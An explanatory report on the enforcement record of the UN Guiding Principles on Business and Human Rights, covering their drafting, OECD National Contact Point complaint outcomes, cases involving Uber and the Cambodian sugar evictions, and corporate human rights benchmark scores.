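# The enforcement record of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

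## What the Guiding Principles ask, and who can enforce them

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles, each with a commentary, on how states and companies should prevent and remedy the harm that business does to people. These harms include forced and child labour, unsafe factories, the eviction of communities, and the handing of customers' data to governments that persecute dissidents. The UN Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011. They apply to every company, whatever its size or country, but are not legally binding. Fifteen years later, it is still hard to say how far they have changed what companies do, partly because of how the text came about and what its drafters left out.

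### How the text came about

Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. A company that mistreats its workers may well break national law, but it generally has no duties under the treaties. That arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, as production moved into long supply chains through countries with weak or unenforced labour laws. *Beyond CSR* (Sherman, 2020) lists some of the cases behind the debate: child labour at Nike's suppliers in South-East Asia, the Nigerian military's hanging of Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others for protesting against Shell's oil operations, and Yahoo's disclosure of a customer's name to the Chinese authorities, who then imprisoned the customer.

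In 2003 a UN expert subcommission approved draft Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations. The Norms would have bound companies directly under international law, with human rights duties as broad as those governments had accepted by treaty. Each company's duties would have extended across its "sphere of influence", which the drafters did not define. Advocacy groups backed the Norms, business associations opposed them, and most governments kept quiet. In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the predecessor of the Human Rights Council, confirmed that the draft had no legal standing. A year later it asked for a Special Representative to start again, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard.

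The Commission at first gave Ruggie two years, mainly to "identify and clarify" existing standards. In 2008 he proposed a framework. The Council welcomed it and gave him until June 2011 to turn it into practical recommendations. Ruggie (2011) reports in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* that by January 2011 the project had held 47 international consultations and ten companies had tested the due diligence provisions internally.

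Ruggie chose not to seek a binding text. According to Sherman, who has written with Ruggie and is sympathetic to the project, Ruggie thought that voluntary schemes were ineffective on their own but that an overarching legal framework was an unrealistic goal for his mandate. Wolfsteller and Li (2022), in *Business and Human Rights Regulation After the UN Guiding Principles*, describe this choice as a deliberate attempt to build the broadest possible consensus, including business, after the Norms had failed.

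Ruggie instead proposed a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) gives examples. A government might set factory safety standards and send inspectors, require companies to report on labour standards among their overseas suppliers, and make export credit conditional on due diligence, while also offering guidance and training. Ruggie's design therefore included laws from the start, and he left states to write them. He told the Council that its endorsement would mark only "the end of the beginning".

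The Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously, but this is limited evidence of commitment. Governments gave up little by agreeing, because the preamble rules out reading the text as creating new obligations under international law. There was also less agreement outside the Council. A statement by academics in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *10th anniversary of the UN Guiding Principles* (2021) accepts that states endorsed the text universally but rejects the wider talk of consensus as historically inaccurate. Six months after the endorsement, Human Rights Watch (2011) was already pressing for more work on the legal gaps that Ruggie had acknowledged, particularly across jurisdictions.

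### The three pillars

The first of Ruggie's three "pillars", the state duty to protect (Principles 1 to 10), restates existing law. A state is not automatically responsible for a company's abuses, but it can breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress them. International law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them from doing so. When a shirt is sewn in one country and sold in another, much therefore depends on what the buying company's home government chooses to do.

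The corporate responsibility to respect human rights (Principles 11 to 24) is the pillar addressed to companies. Ruggie chose the word "responsibility" over "duty" to signal that the pillar is not in itself legally binding. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address the harm it is involved in, wherever it operates and whether or not the local government does its part. Good works elsewhere do not offset the harm, so a company cannot make up for forced labour in its supply chain by building a clinic.

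States and companies share responsibility for access to remedy (Principles 25 to 31). Remedy means whatever puts a harm right for the person harmed, such as compensation, restored land, an apology or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Courts are the main route to remedy, and the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) lists many barriers that keep victims out of them, including cost, a shortage of willing lawyers, and corporate groups that divide legal responsibility among their members. Companies should also run or join grievance mechanisms, which are procedures that let affected people complain to them directly. Principle 31 gives criteria for judging these mechanisms, such as whether people know about them and can trust them.

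### Due diligence, step by step

Most of a company's work under the Guiding Principles is human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it finds, acts on, tracks and reports the harm it may do to people's rights. Lawyers use "due diligence" for checking the risks to a business, for example before a merger, but in the Guiding Principles it concerns the risks to people.

Take a clothing company that buys shirts from a factory. Without telling the company, the factory passes some of the sewing to a workshop where the owner has taken the workers' passports and will not let them leave. The clothing company should already have a public policy commitment, approved at its most senior level, that tells staff and suppliers what it expects of them. It then goes through four steps:

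1. **Assess.** The company cannot inspect every supplier, so it starts where the risk of severe harm is greatest, perhaps a region that relies on migrant labour. It consults workers directly or, where that is impossible, independent experts and local advocates. It ranks what it finds by severity: how grave the harm is, how many people suffer it, and whether anyone can undo it.
2. **Act.** A manager with authority and a budget takes charge. The company presses the factory to get the passports returned and the workers released, if necessary together with other buyers.
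3. **Track.** The company checks whether the workers are in fact free to leave, and asks the workers as well as the auditors.
4. **Communicate.** Because the risk is severe, the company should report formally on how it has dealt with it, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response. It may hold back anything that would endanger the workers or expose legitimate commercial secrets.

The company repeats the process as its suppliers and products change. Sherman notes that the last step does not oblige a company to disclose every issue it finds, or everything it does in response. A company's public report may therefore make its work look much more or much less serious than it is.

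### Causing, contributing and being linked

A company's responsibility to the people harmed depends on how it is involved in the harm. Most of the examples below are adapted from the UN's explanations to fit the clothing trade.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | It denies workers in its own factory the right to organise | Stop, and provide remedy |
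| It contributes to the harm | It sets a delivery date so tight that the supplier cannot meet labour standards | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce what harm remains, and take part in remedy |
| The harm is directly linked to its products through a supplier | The supplier subcontracts, without its knowledge, to a workshop that uses forced labour | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm; it may help with remedy but need not |

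The UN uses "leverage" to mean a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever does the harm. A company that lacks leverage should try to build some, by offering training or joining with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would make things worse for the people it means to help.

The boundary between contribution and linkage is blurred. Ruggie, quoted by Sherman, later said that it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. The clothing company might at first be only linked to the workshop's forced labour, but become a contributor if it learned of the abuse and kept placing the same rushed orders. Responsibility for remedy starts at contribution and can involve a good deal of money,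 so companies have an interest in describing their involvement as linkage. The Guiding Principles set up no body to decide which it is.

### What enforcement is missing

If the clothing company does nothing, no court can hear a claim that it broke the Guiding Principles, and no authority can fine it for breaking them. Reporting is not mandatory either. Companies whose work carries severe risks "should" report formally, but they have no office to file with and face no penalty if they do not report. Ruggie, Rees and Davis write in *Ten Years After* that UN human rights treaties each have a body that monitors compliance, while "soft law", meaning texts that rest on political agreement without legal force, has no oversight or enforcement mechanism. They add that nobody expected such a comprehensive text to become hard law as a single instrument.

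The UN Working Group on business and human rights comes closest to supervising the Guiding Principles. The UN Human Rights Council appoints its five independent experts to promote them. In its first report to the Council, in 2012, the Working Group explained that it could not investigate individual cases because its mandate was broad and its resources were limited. It also has no power to decide complaints, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations* confirms.

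The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights can write letters about alleged abuses. *The UN Working Group on Business and Human Right's work*, an undated summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, counts 19 letters from December 2012 onwards, sent to the state concerned, the company and, where applicable, the company's home state. Such letters set out the alleged facts and the relevant standards, and include questions and requests for follow-up (UN Special Procedures, 2023). A company that ignores one may suffer some embarrassment if the letter becomes public.

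The United Nations nonetheless answers "No" to the question of whether the Guiding Principles are just voluntary. Its argument is that the expectation holds for every company, signed up or not, and that failure can bring legal, financial and reputational consequences. That is fair as far as it goes, but other people have to supply all of those consequences, and they do so through several indirect channels:

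- **Complaint offices.** Governments that adhere to the OECD Guidelines, a set of recommendations to multinational companies with a human rights chapter modelled on the Guiding Principles, run National Contact Points that hear complaints.
- **Public scoring.** Outsiders grade companies against the text, as the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark does, and publish the results.
- **Investors and lenders.** The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private lending arm, put key elements of the corporate responsibility into its performance standards. By Sherman's figures, 92 banks in 37 countries follow those standards, and they cover over 70% of project financing in emerging markets.
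- **National law.** Ordinary labour and safety law already covers part of the ground, and a supply contract can turn a human rights clause into something a court will enforce. Some states, France among them, have gone further and passed due diligence laws, and negotiators have worked on a treaty since 2015.

### From commitment to remedy

The preamble gives the aim as "tangible results for affected individuals and communities". Judging the Guiding Principles by that aim means looking at each step needed to reach it. A company must make a commitment, set up a process, and act on what the process finds. The situation of the people at risk must then improve, and those already harmed must get remedy. Wolfsteller and Li similarly divide effectiveness into the uptake of a norm, the resulting change in behaviour, and the consequences of that change, intended or not.

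The process can fail at any step. The clothing company may publish a policy but give nobody the budget to carry it out. It may carry out an assessment and find the workshop, but keep paying its buyers bonuses for getting the lowest price. Or it may drop the factory, which removes the workshop from its own supply chain but leaves the workers there, sewing for another brand. Even if workers get their passports back and conditions improve, those who left the year before may never receive the wages the owner withheld. Remedy also depends least on the earlier steps, since a court can order compensation from a company that never made a commitment.

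BSR's *UNGPs' 10th Anniversary* (2021), from a business network that would have reason to put things kindly, concedes that corporate commitment and process have not always translated into real-life impact. The UN's ten-year review found broad uptake of due diligence as a concept but called the lack of remedy "the most glaring gap", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights at 10*. There also tends to be more evidence about policies than about working conditions, because anyone can count policies online, while finding out whether a seamstress is free to leave requires visiting her and gaining her trust. In 2022, Wolfsteller and Li wrote that "we still know little" about how far business practices had changed.

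Even if someone showed that forced labour among clothing suppliers had fallen since 2011, it would be difficult to credit the Guiding Principles. They applied to every company from the same day, so there is no comparison group. Comparing early adopters with the rest does not solve this, because a firm that adopts early may already have been more careful, or may have just come through a scandal. Lawsuits, press campaigns and new national laws also influenced companies over the same years. Some of those laws borrow from the Guiding Principles, and others might have passed anyway. Ruggie wanted public law, corporate governance and civil society to reinforce one another, which is sensible as policy but makes the text's own effect very hard to isolate.

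Nolan, Pitts and Ruggie, in *Regulatory framework and Guiding Principles*, describe how a 1999 trade agreement gave Cambodia larger garment quotas in the US market in return for better working conditions, with the International Labour Organization monitoring factories from 2001. Monitoring continued after the quotas ended in 2005, which gave researchers a better chance to examine what happened without the reward. People still disagree about the results. Some critics say that poverty wages and precarious work persisted without penalties to back the programme, while others say that buyers concerned about their reputations keep up the pressure. The Guiding Principles have had no comparable change in incentives to study. The more promising evidence comes from individual cases with a documented sequence of complaint, company reply and workplace change.

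## Complaints against companies and what they achieved

National Contact Points have handled complaints against companies since 2000 and publish at least an outline of how each case ended. Each of the 52 governments that adhere to the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has one of these offices. They judge companies against the OECD Guidelines, not the UN Guiding Principles, but a complaint about forced labour raises much the same questions under either.

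### How a complaint proceeds

Anyone in the world can complain about a company that operates in or from an adhering country, and filing is free. If the complaint concerns several adhering countries, their offices agree on which will lead. The lead office makes an initial assessment of whether the issues merit further examination, without yet deciding whether the company did anything wrong.

If the office accepts the complaint, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. If the company refuses, the office can examine the matter itself and publish a final statement, usually with recommendations and sometimes with a finding, called a determination, on whether the company observed the OECD Guidelines. Where relevant, the office should later check whether the company did what it agreed to or what the office recommended.

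These offices, called National Contact Points (NCPs), have little power over companies. The UK NCP's *Final statement* on the sugar organisation Bonsucro says that the office is not a statutory body and cannot require anyone to give it information. NCPs also cannot impose penalties, although accountability.tools' *OECD NCP* notes that a determination may have reputational, political or financial consequences. Only seven of the 52 offices issued determinations in cases closed between 2023 and 2025. In 2024, 41% of the offices had the equivalent of one full-time employee or fewer.

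### The 2025 figures

National Contact Points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Individuals filed 71% of them, up from 23% a year earlier, while the numbers from NGOs and trade unions changed little. The OECD thinks publicity may explain part of the increase, so the increase is weak evidence that companies behaved worse.

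Most of those 120 complaints are still far from an outcome. The offices closed 56 cases in 2025, many of which had been filed years earlier. They rejected 26 at the initial assessment and accepted the other 30 for further examination. NGOs had the highest acceptance rate, with about 12 of their 14 complaints accepted, compared with only about 11 of 28 from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals may struggle to build a viable case or misunderstand what the offices can do.

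Seven of the 30 cases accepted and concluded in 2025 ended in agreement. The OECD also reports that 40% of accepted cases went to mediation and that 25% of those led to agreement, which works out at three agreements from 12 mediations. The two counts can both be right if the parties settled the other four cases without mediation. In that case, mediation settled only about one in ten of the accepted cases. There were also seven agreements in 2024. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* attributes four of those to mediation and mentions two that the parties reached outside the procedure.

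The remaining 23 cases ended without agreement, about nine of them because the company declined mediation. Nearly all 23 final statements contained recommendations. Seven contained determinations, all finding that the company had not observed the OECD Guidelines. The offices issue determinations mostly when a company has refused to take part or the two sides have failed to settle, so these findings do not show that complainants are always right. Concluded cases took an average of 883 days, or about 29 months, compared with an indicative timeline of 12 to 14 months.

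| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 44 | 52 | 56 |
| Share accepted after initial assessment | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediated cases that ended in agreement | 8 of 11 | 4 of 7 | about 3 of 12 |
| Cases without agreement where the company declined mediation | 64% | 56% | 39% |
| Cases without agreement that ended in a determination | 36% | 22% | 30% |

The success rate of mediation fell from 73% to 25% in two years, but with so few cases, a handful of outcomes can change the rate a lot. Companies also became more willing to attend over the same period. If those that newly agreed to attend were more reluctant than the rest, a lower rate of agreement would be expected. The 2024 column comes from that year's report. The later report gives 59% for refusals and 12% for determinations in 2024, so it is unclear how much the use of determinations grew in 2025.

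### Agreements, recommendations and remedy

According to the OECD, agreements are often confidential and may provide for compensation, further dialogue or better due diligence, so an agreement does not necessarily bring a remedy. In 2023 an international food and hotel workers' union complained about Lombard Odier, a Swiss bank with an investment in the hotel operator Nagaworld, where the union alleged that workers had been dismissed and strikers imprisoned. The bank and the union agreed on a joint human rights commitment and a plan to bring other investors together to press the operator. The OECD counts this as a success in its figures. The agreement may have helped the strikers eventually, but the OECD's summary mentions neither jobs nor compensation for them.

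OECD Watch, the network that represents civil society groups at the OECD, applies a stricter test. It follows complaints from communities and NGOs and asks whether the victims obtained remedy. Its study *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015) covered 250 complaints from the first 15 years of the procedure. According to SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, the study concluded that the offices rejected far too many complaints outright. The "vast majority" of those they accepted did not end the misconduct, compensate the victims or change how the company behaved.

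The yearly counts since then have stayed low. OECD Watch's *Out of 18 OECD Guidelines complaints filed in 2017* (2018), which despite its title covers cases concluded that year, found no remedy in 13 of them. For 2018, OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) counted two cases with remedy. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* reports three agreements through the offices and one outside the procedure. It also finds that offices now accept the overwhelming majority of these complaints, so the first of the 2015 criticisms applies much less than it did. The network still sees good results from only a small minority of offices. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices,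 but concludes that voluntary standards do not make companies act responsibly and calls for binding regulation.

The OECD argues that a case can produce concrete results through recommendations, determinations and follow-up even if the parties don't reach an agreement. Its report includes a complaint that SOMO, a Dutch research centre, brought for 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar over the sale of Telenor's local phone business. The parties agreed to explore a digital security relief mechanism for people at risk from the data they had left behind, but then disagreed about it. In December 2025 the Norwegian office found Telenor's due diligence insufficient and recommended that the company keep working on the mechanism, including by supporting it financially. If Telenor does so, people in Myanmar could get help without a final settlement.

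Little is known about how often companies follow such recommendations. Sixteen cases concluded in 2024 had plans for follow-up, but the offices reported on only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out the recommendations in full in two of those six cases and carried out none in another two, while the office drew no conclusion in the remaining two. Even a good result may concern paperwork more than working conditions, because an office can recommend a better policy and then check that the company wrote one.

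### Uber's automated suspensions

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a trade union, complained to the Dutch National Contact Point about Uber's treatment of drivers in countries including Costa Rica, India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. According to the OECD, the Dutch office took the lead because a Dutch Uber company holds the contracts of drivers in several of these countries. Both sides accepted the offer of help but could not agree on terms of reference, so mediation never began.

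The office published its determination in May 2025, four years after the complaint. It found that Uber had not met its due diligence obligations on drivers' earnings, which risked falling short of a living wage. Uber deactivated drivers' accounts, cutting them off from work, without enough transparency or an effective way for them to complain. The office considered this especially serious given the role of algorithms in the decisions and the allegations of racial bias. It also found that Uber had not involved drivers and their representatives enough in decisions about their working conditions.

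The office recommended changes on all three points and planned to follow up after a year, but it awarded the drivers nothing. IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025) urged the International Labour Conference, which adopts international labour standards, to draw on the recommendations when designing new ones.

Another Dutch authority, the Data Protection Authority, was examining some of the same conduct under binding law, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about individual drivers. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks the fine as the second-largest so far under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to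 *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The violations occurred between 2018 and 2022, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Uber says it dropped the policies years ago and will appeal.

The fine puts far more pressure on Uber than a recommendation does, but it took about six years, longer than the complaint to the National Contact Point. A fine does not in itself compensate a driver who lost work, and neither procedure had brought the drivers any money. The two procedures only partly overlap, because privacy law covers the automated decisions but not the level of pay, and the National Contact Point could consider drivers well outside Europe.

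National Contact Points were already dealing with algorithms before the OECD adopted its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI in 2026. The OECD expects that the guidance may further change their role in complaints about how companies develop and use AI. Information and communication companies, a group that includes social media and AI firms, faced 13 complaints in 2025, nearly double the historical average. An AI developer could decline mediation, as any other company can.

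### The Cambodian sugar evictions

The families in the Bonsucro case eventually received money. In 2008 the Cambodian government granted 70-year land concessions to three companies connected to Mitr Phol, a Thai sugar producer that supplied Coca-Cola and Nestlé. Thailand's National Human Rights Commission later found that land had been illegally seized and that homes, crops and livestock had been destroyed.

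In 2010 Mitr Phol joined Bonsucro, a London-based body that promotes sustainable sugar cane. Campaigners complained to Bonsucro the next year, and Mitr Phol left. Bonsucro said the company would have to re-engage with the complaint before it could return, but readmitted it in 2015 without re-examining the complaint. A few months later the Thai commission found that Mitr Phol had breached its responsibilities under the Guiding Principles and said it should compensate the families. Mitr Phol did not pay. In 2018 Bonsucro dismissed a second complaint.

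Neither Thailand nor Cambodia has a National Contact Point (NCP), but Bonsucro is a British company, so the American group Inclusive Development International and two Cambodian organisations took their complaint about it to the UK NCP in March 2019. Mediation failed in May 2020. In January 2022 the UK NCP found that Bonsucro had readmitted Mitr Phol without adequate due diligence and had failed to use its leverage over the company.

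The UK NCP treated Bonsucro as directly linked to the evictions rather than as contributing to them, and found no breach of the provision on remedy. It recommended only that Bonsucro continually improve its internal processes. Bonsucro's *Response to final statement from NCP on complaint under OECD Guidelines* (2022) described the standards at issue as voluntary.

The complaint led Bonsucro to introduce a new due diligence process for members, with annual self-assessments. Its rules also allow it to suspend members who break its code. But the UK NCP's *Follow-up statement* found the outcomes of Bonsucro's monitoring of Mitr Phol "unclear", and in 2023 the complainants reported that Mitr Phol had still done nothing to repair the harm to the families.

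The families had also sued Mitr Phol in Thailand in April 2018, under national law rather than the Guiding Principles. According to Inclusive Development International's *Cambodia*, the first court refused to let some 700 families sue as a group, but that decision was reversed on appeal in 2020, and Mitr Phol failed to have the case dismissed in 2022. Shortly before the trial, the court ordered mediation, and the parties settled in February 2025. Mitr Phol made a "substantial, though undisclosed, donation", according to *Displaced Cambodian families reach long-awaited settlement with Thai sugar giant*. By April 2026, the last payments had gone out to more than 600 families.

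The OECD presents the Mitr Phol settlement as an agreement reached during the follow-up to a complaint, which is accurate but leaves out the lawsuit. Inclusive Development International gives most of the credit to the court case, together with years of pressure on Mitr Phol's customers. It says it also used the UK NCP's follow-up to get Bonsucro to press Mitr Phol on the eve of the trial, and that this contributed to the settlement. The parties' own account, in Inclusive Development International's *Cambodian families reach resolution with Thai sugar company, Mitr Phol*, mentions only the legal proceedings and the court mediation. The complaint probably helped, but Mitr Phol had resisted paying for more than nine years after the Thai commission's finding and settled only when it faced a trial.

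### What stands between victims and remedy

The Cambodian families faced several of the barriers to remedy that the United Nations lists. The founders of Inclusive Development International had helped them since 2010, and they also had support from Cambodian organisations and a team of Thai lawyers. Most people with a grievance against a company have no such help. A National Contact Point charges no fee, but someone has to assemble the evidence and pursue the case for two or three years.

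The concessions were in the names of three Cambodian companies, which the campaigners had to trace back to Mitr Phol. Bonsucro argued to the UK NCP that its member was a single Thai company, not a group. The complainants replied that senior Mitr Phol figures had served as directors of all three companies, and that the three had applied for their concessions on the same day. The UK NCP accepted that the companies were connected to Mitr Phol.

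The evidence was harder to get because the land was in Cambodia, the court was in Bangkok, and Coca-Cola's records of its own enquiries into Mitr Phol were in the United States. In 2021 the campaigners asked a federal court in Georgia for those records. The court ordered Coca-Cola to hand them over, an order the UK NCP had no power to make.

Complaining was also dangerous. Hoy Mai, a community leader who became the lead plaintiff, travelled 300 miles to Phnom Penh while pregnant to petition the prime minister. The authorities arrested her, and she gave birth in prison. A mediator in London or a judge in Bangkok could not have protected her from arrest or imprisonment.

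Inclusive Development International says more than 2,000 families in 26 villages were displaced, roughly three times the number that shared in the settlement. The communities had sought the return of their land as well as compensation, but received only money, about 17 years after they lost their fields.

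## Reviews, surveys and scores of company practice

Reviews and scores cover many more companies than complaints do, because a complaint requires somebody with the time and support to pursue it. But most reviews and scores rely on what companies write about themselves.

### The UN's ten-year review

*Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights at 10* (2021), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, is the official account of the principles' first decade. The group began the review in July 2020 and, with its partners, held more than 30 online consultations with business associations, trade unions, governments, investors, indigenous peoples' networks and others. An open call for comments and an online questionnaire drew over 200 responses, according to the group's own summary. Law firms contributed free research. One reviewed 174 letters that UN experts had sent to companies,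 and another searched court decisions from more than 50 jurisdictions for references to the Guiding Principles.

The group saw the most progress in the rules of other institutions. The International Labour Organization had added human rights due diligence to its declaration on multinationals, FIFA had added it to its policies, and some governments had begun to write it into law. Companies had changed less. Of the 229 that the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scored in 2020, 46.2% got no points for due diligence. Trade unions told the group that companies taking their first steps on human rights often still refused to deal with unions. Since 2015, about 120 companies had brought 339 lawsuits that the group regards as attempts to silence critics. The group also agreed with African civil society organisations that victims have many procedures to choose from but too rarely obtain a remedy.

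All this is weak evidence about the effect of the Guiding Principles. The Working Group has a mandate to promote the text, and it heard mostly from people who already worked with the Principles. The responses cannot represent companies in general, because campaigners with grievances have more reason to answer a UN questionnaire on human rights than companies that ignore the subject. The review also has no comparison group, and the Working Group calls quantifying the text's success "fundamentally a futile exercise". The Working Group's criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise, since a promoter has little motive to invent failures.

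The review also cites a survey of eight sustainability ratings and indices, together with the disclosures of about 400 companies. Reading documents avoids the bias that arises when companies choose whether to answer a survey, but it favours companies that publish a lot. The vast majority of these companies reported what they had spent or done, but not the results. A clothing company might report how many factory managers it had trained without saying whether any worker got a confiscated passport back. The Working Group concluded that there were "still no clear data to assess the human rights performance of businesses".

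### How the benchmark scores a company

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, published by the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance, dates from 2017 and covers large companies in food and agriculture, clothing, mining and energy extraction, electronics manufacturing and car making. The full method, set out in the Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024), has seven areas. Policy commitments and board oversight count for 5% each, management systems and due diligence for 15% each, and remedy and grievance mechanisms for 20%. The other 40% is for performance, half for specific practices such as paying a living wage and half for the company's response to serious allegations.

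Each area contains several indicators, and each indicator contains elements that a researcher marks as met or unmet. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025), a shortened version for the 2026 round, lists four elements for purchasing. A clothing company meets them if it:

- describes how it stops low prices and short deadlines from harming workers
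- describes how it pays suppliers on time and in full
- commits itself to responsible purchasing in its contracts
- reviews the effects of its own planning and costing.

If it meets only the second, it scores about 0.9 of a point out of 100, a quarter of the roughly 3.6 points the indicator is worth.

The researchers work mainly from the company's website, policies and reports. They apply strict rules on wording, giving the mark to a company that "is committed to respecting" a standard but not to one that "strives to ensure" respect for it. They do not ask the supplier whether it received the money. Each company can comment on a draft of its assessment and send in more evidence. The researchers use the press and other outside sources only for serious allegations, and they still judge the company's response from its own account.

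### Changes from 2018 to 2023

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) covers five rounds of assessments and 244 companies. Because the questions changed over the years, it compares each company's first and latest assessments on only 96 elements that remained highly comparable. On that measure, 64% of companies improved and 36% stagnated or regressed. About half of those that improved gained no more than ten percentage points. The time between the two assessments varies considerably. Carmakers were assessed only in 2020 and 2022, while clothing companies could have results from both 2018 and 2023.

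| Area | Average share of requirements met, latest assessment | Change since first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 points |
| Board-level accountability | 21% | +7 points |
| Management systems | 30% | +7 points |
| Due diligence | 25% | +4 points |
| Remedy and grievance mechanisms | 28% | +6 points |
| Practices | 15% | +4 points |

Companies did best on policy, which is the easiest thing to change, and worst on practices. Their due diligence was also stronger in the early steps than in the later ones. The share of companies that reported identifying risks in their own operations rose from 30% to 42%, and 45% now report identifying risks in their supply chains. The share that reported working out which risks were most serious stayed at 32%. The share that reported acting on the most serious supply chain risks stayed at 16% overall, but it rose among companies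 from countries with due diligence laws and fell among the rest.

Buyers have also asked more of their suppliers without making it easier to comply. Companies now meet nearly half of the requirements on writing human rights into supplier contracts, a gain of nine points. They meet only 12% of those on responsible purchasing, which includes paying on time and avoiding last-minute changes to orders, a gain of one point. Of the 181 companies scored on purchasing, 158 gave no evidence of responsible practices. The World Benchmarking Alliance warns that suppliers that have to meet both the human rights terms and the buyer's purchasing demands may hide abuses for fear of losing the contract.

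It also identifies 30 top performers that gained 35 points on purchasing and now meet 72% of the requirements. If this is right, a company can change its purchasing within a few years, at least on paper. But the figures are hard to reconcile, since 158 companies without any evidence would leave only 23 with some, fewer than the 30 top performers.

Companies that improved their management systems tended to improve in other areas too, and the change in management systems statistically accounts for 47% of the variation in the other improvements. The benchmark infers that better management causes those improvements. That may be right, but a company that just published a fuller report would also score higher on both management systems and the other areas.

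### Grievance mechanisms and serious allegations

Grievance mechanisms spread quickly over the same rounds. 90% of companies had one for their own workers by their latest assessment. The share with one open to supply chain workers rose from 48% to 68%, and the share with one open to outside individuals and communities rose from 41% to 66%.

It is much less clear whether these mechanisms work. Only 14% of companies published details such as how long a response would take, down six percentage points, and 6% explained how users had helped to design or assess the mechanism. The share that described how they had provided or would provide remedy nearly doubled to 27%. Under the 2026 rules, however, a company that has identified no harm can earn the mark by describing what it would do if it found some. These figures do not show how many people complained or what they received.

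The 870 serious allegations that the researchers have assessed since 2018 relate more directly to what happened to people. Supply chains accounted for 57% of them (the same report says "over 60%" elsewhere) and for 91% of those involving clothing companies. Forced labour was by far the most common subject in food and agriculture. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that too many allegations received no reply. Most companies that replied only acknowledged the issue, without talking to those affected or providing meaningful remedy.

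The number of allegations is a poor measure of harm. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights calls it "deeply insufficient", partly because many victims cannot reach a complaint procedure. Changes in the mix of allegations are also hard to interpret. Health and safety fell from 34% to 16% of the allegations against extractive companies, which could mean that mines became safer or that people complained more about other things.

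### The 2026 round

The latest results, published in January 2026, look far better. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, 80% of companies improved on their previous assessment and 20% stagnated or regressed. (An earlier summary, in the Alliance's *WBA benchmarks find fewer than 10% of world's most influential companies assess* (2026), says nearly one in four regressed.) Boards now review human rights strategy at 75% of the companies, up from 47% in the previous round. While 87% include human rights in supplier contracts, only 39% commit to responsible purchasing. Only 24% disclose the names and locations of their significant suppliers, and 10% assess how human rights risks relate to their business model.

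The 39% counts companies that make a commitment to responsible purchasing, whereas the earlier 12% was for practices, so the two figures don't show that responsible purchasing tripled. They also cover different companies. For 2026 the organisers chose 105 companies that they had scored before and that ranked in the top 20 of their sector on a separate set of social indicators. The organisers also made marks easier to get by counting each element of an indicator by itself. In earlier rounds a company had to meet all the basic requirements of an indicator before it could earn anything for the advanced ones.

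The 2026 round also left out the two performance areas, practices and responses to allegations, which together carry 40% of the total in the full method. It kept 23 of that method's 63 indicators. The World Benchmarking Alliance calls this a "strategic and temporary adaptation to current operational realities". Remedy and grievance mechanisms now make up 34% of the score. Eni, the Italian energy company, came first with 94.4 out of 100 and full marks for remedy and due diligence, but the benchmark did not assess its practices or its responses to allegations.

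The finding that 80% improved is more reliable than the levels because it is based on tracking companies over time, but companies that already outperform their peers may be more inclined than others to keep improving. Results are much worse in the wider sample covered by the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Kick-starting 2026* (2026). Of 2,000 of the world's most influential companies, 338 identify human rights risks in their supply chains, 202 of those also assess the risks, and only 130 go on to act on them.

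Scores also depend heavily on the questions asked. Food and agriculture companies in the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark met 58% of the requirements. In the same year KnowTheChain, a benchmark that covers only forced labour, gave 45 large food and drink companies an average of 15 out of 100, lower than in its previous round, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Agri-food companies' business practices exacerbate vulnerability of millions of workers*. Neither score measures how common forced labour is.

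Companies score higher on policy than on practice in every scoring, which makes this gap a more reliable finding than any of the score levels. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) finds the gap among US companies in all three benchmarks published early that year. In KnowTheChain, US companies led on commitment and governance but scored below the global average on purchasing and remedy. Companies like to publicise good work, so when they publish a policy and say nothing about practice, they probably have little practice to report.

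### Disclosure, investor pressure and working conditions

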